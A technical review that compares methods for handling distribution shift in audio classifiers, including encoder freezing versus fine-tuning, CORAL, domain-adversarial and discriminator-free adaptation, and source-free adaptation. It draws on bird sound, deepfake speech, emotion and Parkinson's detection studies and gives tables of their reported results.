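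*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* tested adversarial training on BirdSet, where the training clips are targeted recordings and the test clips come from unattended microphones. Compared with ordinary training using the same standard augmentation, it raised mean average precision, averaged over seven sites, from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned examples of each species. The gains were largest in Peru (from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32, respectively) and New York (from 0.37 to 0.44 for both). In Hawaii, ConvNeXt got slightly worse and the other network's score did not change.

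These gains are credible because the settings came from Powdermill Nature Reserve, which is separate from the seven test sites, though this still required labeled field recordings from Powdermill. Sites with a larger estimated difference between training and test audio tended to gain more. The rank correlations were 0.43 and 0.75 for two versions of the method, but with only seven sites, even the higher one could be due to chance.

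### Freezing the encoder or training it

Fine-tuning the whole encoder usually gives the best in-corpus score, but it may overwrite general knowledge that would have helped on other corpora. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear head on ten image tasks. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different source (59% against 66%).

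Kumar and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy with a simple network that computes v·Bx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the head. A new head starts with random weights, so its early errors are large, and training changes B to reduce them. These updates change B only for the directions in which the training inputs vary. An input that lies in another direction still gets the old features, but the head has adapted to the new ones. Training the head first reduces the problem, because a head that already fits the features needs little change in B. In the image experiments, head-first training followed by full fine-tuning beat plain fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. They added that plain fine-tuning can still do better if the pretrained features are poor or the two sources are very similar.

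The most direct speech test so far is on fake-speech detection. In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, without augmentation or pooling, and averaged three runs. They used development data from the same corpus to choose when to stop fine-tuning. XLSR-53 is a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 encoder, and XEUS is a larger encoder pretrained on 4,057 languages. The table gives equal error rates (EERs).

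| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, phone speech | ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | 2.5% | 11.8% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| XLSR-53, frozen | 15.1% | 26.1% | 29.0% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| XEUS, frozen | 2.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

With the same encoder, fine-tuning worked better than freezing on every test set. Frozen XEUS beat fine-tuned XLSR-53 by 11 points on ASVspoof 5 and narrowly on phone speech, but did worse on the other two unfamiliar sets. The study did not fine-tune XEUS, so its results are stronger evidence for using a better encoder than for freezing one. XEUS also had an advantage on some test sets because its pretraining data include VCTK and MLS, the sources of much of the genuine speech in ASVspoof.

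Other speech results are mixed on whether fine-tuning the encoder helps. On ASVspoof 5, *Towards Scalable AASIST* (2025) reports an EER of 8.8% with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder and 21.7% with a trainable one. *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection* (2026) reports the opposite for Whisper, with an F1 on In-the-Wild of 76.5% after fine-tuning and 55.0% with a weighted average of frozen layers. The fine-tuned WavLM detector of Pham and colleagues, trained on pooled data, was 7 points more accurate than the frozen one on the same clips, but its AUC was 0.83 against 0.82. Fine-tuning therefore mostly moved scores to the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off and barely improved the ranking.

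Partial freezing is a compromise between fine-tuning the whole model and freezing the entire encoder. *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization* (2024) tested it in speech recognition. Freezing the entire encoder worked badly, but freezing only its first, convolutional layers lowered the word error rate on Common Voice, which was not in the training data, by 3.5 points in English and 2.3 in Danish compared with full fine-tuning.

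Small differences between such recipes are hard to trust. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recipes on nine pretrained encoders, using only in-corpus tests. In emotion recognition, freezing the convolutional layers and the first four transformer layers raised accuracy from 55.4% to 70.1% for a small wav2vec 2.0 encoder, but lowered it from 73.6% to 70.1% for the large WavLM. One recipe for identifying speakers with the small WavLM scored 72.4%, 0.1% and 71.0% in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

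### Matching statistics with unlabelled target audio

The simplest methods use unlabelled target audio to adjust the source vectors to match the target corpus. Correlation alignment (CORAL) transforms the source vectors so that their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together, equals that of the target vectors. A classifier then trains on the transformed vectors and their labels.

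Thani, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, applied CORAL as the last of four steps on top of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder. They trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on Fake-or-Real, a balanced corpus. Accuracy rose from 52.0%, barely above chance, to 62.7%. CORAL accounted for 3.2 of the 10.7 points gained, and selecting the features that best separated the classes in the source corpus accounted for 3.5 without using any target audio.

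The detector still scored far below the 96.2% reached by a detector trained and tested on Fake-or-Real. Thani and colleagues fixed the settings in advance after preliminary experiments, but they do not say which corpus they used in those experiments. They ran everything with one random seed and had no pooled baseline because their only other corpus was the target.

### The classifier as its own discriminator

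When unlabelled target audio is available, the second head of a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is trained as a discriminator that tells source vectors from target vectors. A conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions, so it can compare, for example, angry source clips with target clips that the classifier predicts are angry. Training either network can be unstable if the discriminator becomes much better or worse than the encoder.

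Kaloga and Kodrasi removed the discriminator by adapting a method from image classification, the discriminator-free adversarial learning network (DALN). It uses the fact that a classifier is usually confident on source clips and less sure on target clips. A batch of B clips and K classes gives a prediction matrix with one row per clip and one column per class, each row summing to 1. The method compares the source matrix C_s with the target matrix C_t:

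D = (‖C_s‖* − ‖C_t‖*) / B.

Here ‖C‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. If every clip gets the same prediction, the matrix has only one such direction, so the nuclear norm is small. It is also small if the predictions give each emotion nearly the same probability. The table shows this for two clips and two emotions, anger and sadness.

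| Predictions (anger, sadness) | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, confident and varied | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Target, unsure | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Target, same answer for both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.28 and 0 | 1.28 |
| Target, emotions swapped | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 1.80 |

For the unsure target predictions, D is (1.80 − 1.20)/2 = 0.30. Training updates the classifier's final layer to increase D, so that layer acts as a discriminator, and updates the small network beneath it to reduce D. A gradient reversal between the two allows both updates in one step. The ordinary classification loss on the labelled source clips keeps the classifier accurate on those clips. The pretrained encoder stays frozen.

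In the last row of the table, swapped emotions give the same nuclear norm as correct ones, so D is zero even though both target predictions may be wrong. The method therefore encourages confident and varied predictions on the target corpus, but these are correct only if the source and target classes already lie close enough together.

The nuclear norm is also higher when the predicted classes are evenly mixed. In a batch of 32 clips with perfect, fully confident predictions, the norm is 11.3 if four emotions have eight clips each, and 9.3 if 26 clips are neutral and the other three emotions have two each. Maximising the norm on a mostly neutral target corpus may therefore make the classifier predict emotions that are not there.

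### Results on emotion and Parkinson's disease

Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned the strength of each method separately on held-out source speakers, without target labels. The main exception is the choice of encoder layer for emotion, which relied on labelled EmoDB clips. The table shows changes in unweighted average recall (UAR) from the unadapted classifier on the English emotion corpora.

| Source → target | Unadapted UAR | Transfer loss | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
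|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D → IEMOCAP | 50.1% | 16.3 | +5.3 | +6.8 | +7.6 |
| CREMA-D → MSP-Podcast | 39.2% | −1.8 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| IEMOCAP → CREMA-D | 57.6% | 28.8 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +16.7 |
| IEMOCAP → MSP-Podcast | 38.5% | −1.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| MSP-Podcast → CREMA-D | 36.8% | 49.6 | −6.5 | −8.1 | +4.0 |
| MSP-Podcast → IEMOCAP | 38.0% | 28.4 | +3.4 | +6.8 | +14.4 |
| Average | 43.4% | 20.0 | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |

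DALN recovered about a third of the transfer loss on average. It gained almost nothing on MSP-Podcast, where there was no measured transfer loss to recover. Results had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across random seeds, so changes of a point or two mean little.

Across the four acted corpora in different languages, DALN raised UAR by 5.0 points on average, while CDAN lowered it by 0.2 and DANN by 8.2. DANN helped in only two of the 12 pairs. Its worst result was from the French CaFE to the German EmoDB, cutting UAR from 51.3% to 25.7%. CDAN helped in five pairs and gave the largest single gain, 22.3 points from CaFE to CREMA-D, which was twice DALN's gain on that pair.

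DALN lowered performance by 2.4 to 7.9 points in four pairs, the four with CREMA-D or EmoDB as the source and CaFE or the Italian EMOVO as the target. The study does not explain the pattern, and a user with unlabelled audio would have no direct way to detect the drop.

For the noise trials, Kaloga and Kodrasi added living-room, meeting-room, cafeteria or traffic noise to each corpus at five levels, from as powerful as the speech to 100 times weaker. They set the strength of each method once per corpus, using cafeteria noise at a middle level. Over the seven emotion corpora, DALN gained 4.0 points on average, CDAN gained 2.0 and DANN lost 1.2. On EmoDB, DALN lost 4.4 points, CDAN 11.9 and DANN 19.6.

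The largest average gain was in detecting Parkinson's disease from PC-GITA, a corpus of read Spanish from 100 speakers. Accuracy was 86.3% on clean speech and 62.1% in noise. DALN added 14.6 points, CDAN 10.7 and DANN 10.2.

All these gains are relative to a classifier trained only on the source corpus. The noise trials did not test adding noise to the labelled training clips. That method reduced errors considerably in Baranger and Maison's speech-command experiments, so adaptation might have added little to it. The noisy target was also a copy of the source corpus, with the same class balance and style of speech, whereas real target audio usually differs in both. The trials on the English corpora lacked a baseline trained on both of the other labelled corpora together.

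### Adapting without the source corpus

Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, tested eight methods for adapting a trained classifier to unlabelled target audio without the original training data. They worked with bird sounds, tuning every method on one labelled site, the High Sierra, with about 200 experiments per method, then testing it at six other sites. The baseline was the unadapted classifier. The table gives mean average precision, computed for each clip, for four of the methods.

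| Method | Sierra Nevada | Powdermill | Hawaii | Caples | New York | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 46.6 |
| Entropy minimisation | 50.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 43.7 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| Pseudo-labels | 62.8 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
| Neighbour clustering | 59.0 | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| NOTELA | 66.0 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 |

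Entropy minimisation, which trains the classifier to be more certain, lowered the score at every site. Because a recording can contain several species, the classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction for each one, and it can become perfectly certain by predicting no for all of them. Pseudo-labelling, which trains the classifier on its own most probable predictions, raised the score by 8.2 points at the tuning site but lowered it by 23.8 in Hawaii, so a gain on one labelled corpus did not guarantee a gain on another.

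Boudiaf and colleagues' own method, NOTELA, scored highest on this measure at all six sites. It randomly switches off parts of the network while training on pseudo-labels and gives similar labels to clips with similar vectors. The average gain was 10.4 points, but only 4.4 when every species counted equally, so common species benefited more than rare ones.

### Adding labelled target clips

A user who can label some target audio can train on it directly. Xie and colleagues set aside 19,962 of their social media clips for training and tested on clips from different accounts. The table gives the EERs of the same detector as before.

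| Training data | In-the-Wild | Fake Speech Wild | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media clips only | 48.1% | 16.4% | 38.1% |
| Three public corpora | 9.6% | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Public corpora and social media clips | 9.4% | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| The same, with distorted public clips | 5.2% | 11.6% | 3.5% |

The lowest average EER, 3.54%, is well below the 11.6% on social media clips because three of the five test sets come from the public training corpora and have EERs below 0.5%. The labelled clips reduced the social media error by 4.7 points, and augmentation reduced it by a further 1.0. The 4.7 points are a fair estimate of what the target labels added, since the baseline was pooled training. The augmentation gain is slightly optimistic because Xie and colleagues chose the type of distortion by its average on the same five test sets.

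Training on clips from the target domain can make a classifier worse on other data. For the detector trained on distorted public clips, adding social media clips to the training data raised the equal error rate (EER) on In-the-Wild from 3.6% to 5.2%.

Gains are larger when the initial error is higher. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) tested detectors that find the synthetic parts of a recording. One trained on PartialSpoof had an equal error rate of 41.5% on another corpus, LlamaPartialSpoof, and 6.0% after fine-tuning on part of that corpus. A second detector's rate fell from 33.8% to 1.3%. The fine-tuning and test clips come from the same collection, so some of this gain may come from learning how that collection was made, which would not help with fakes from another source.
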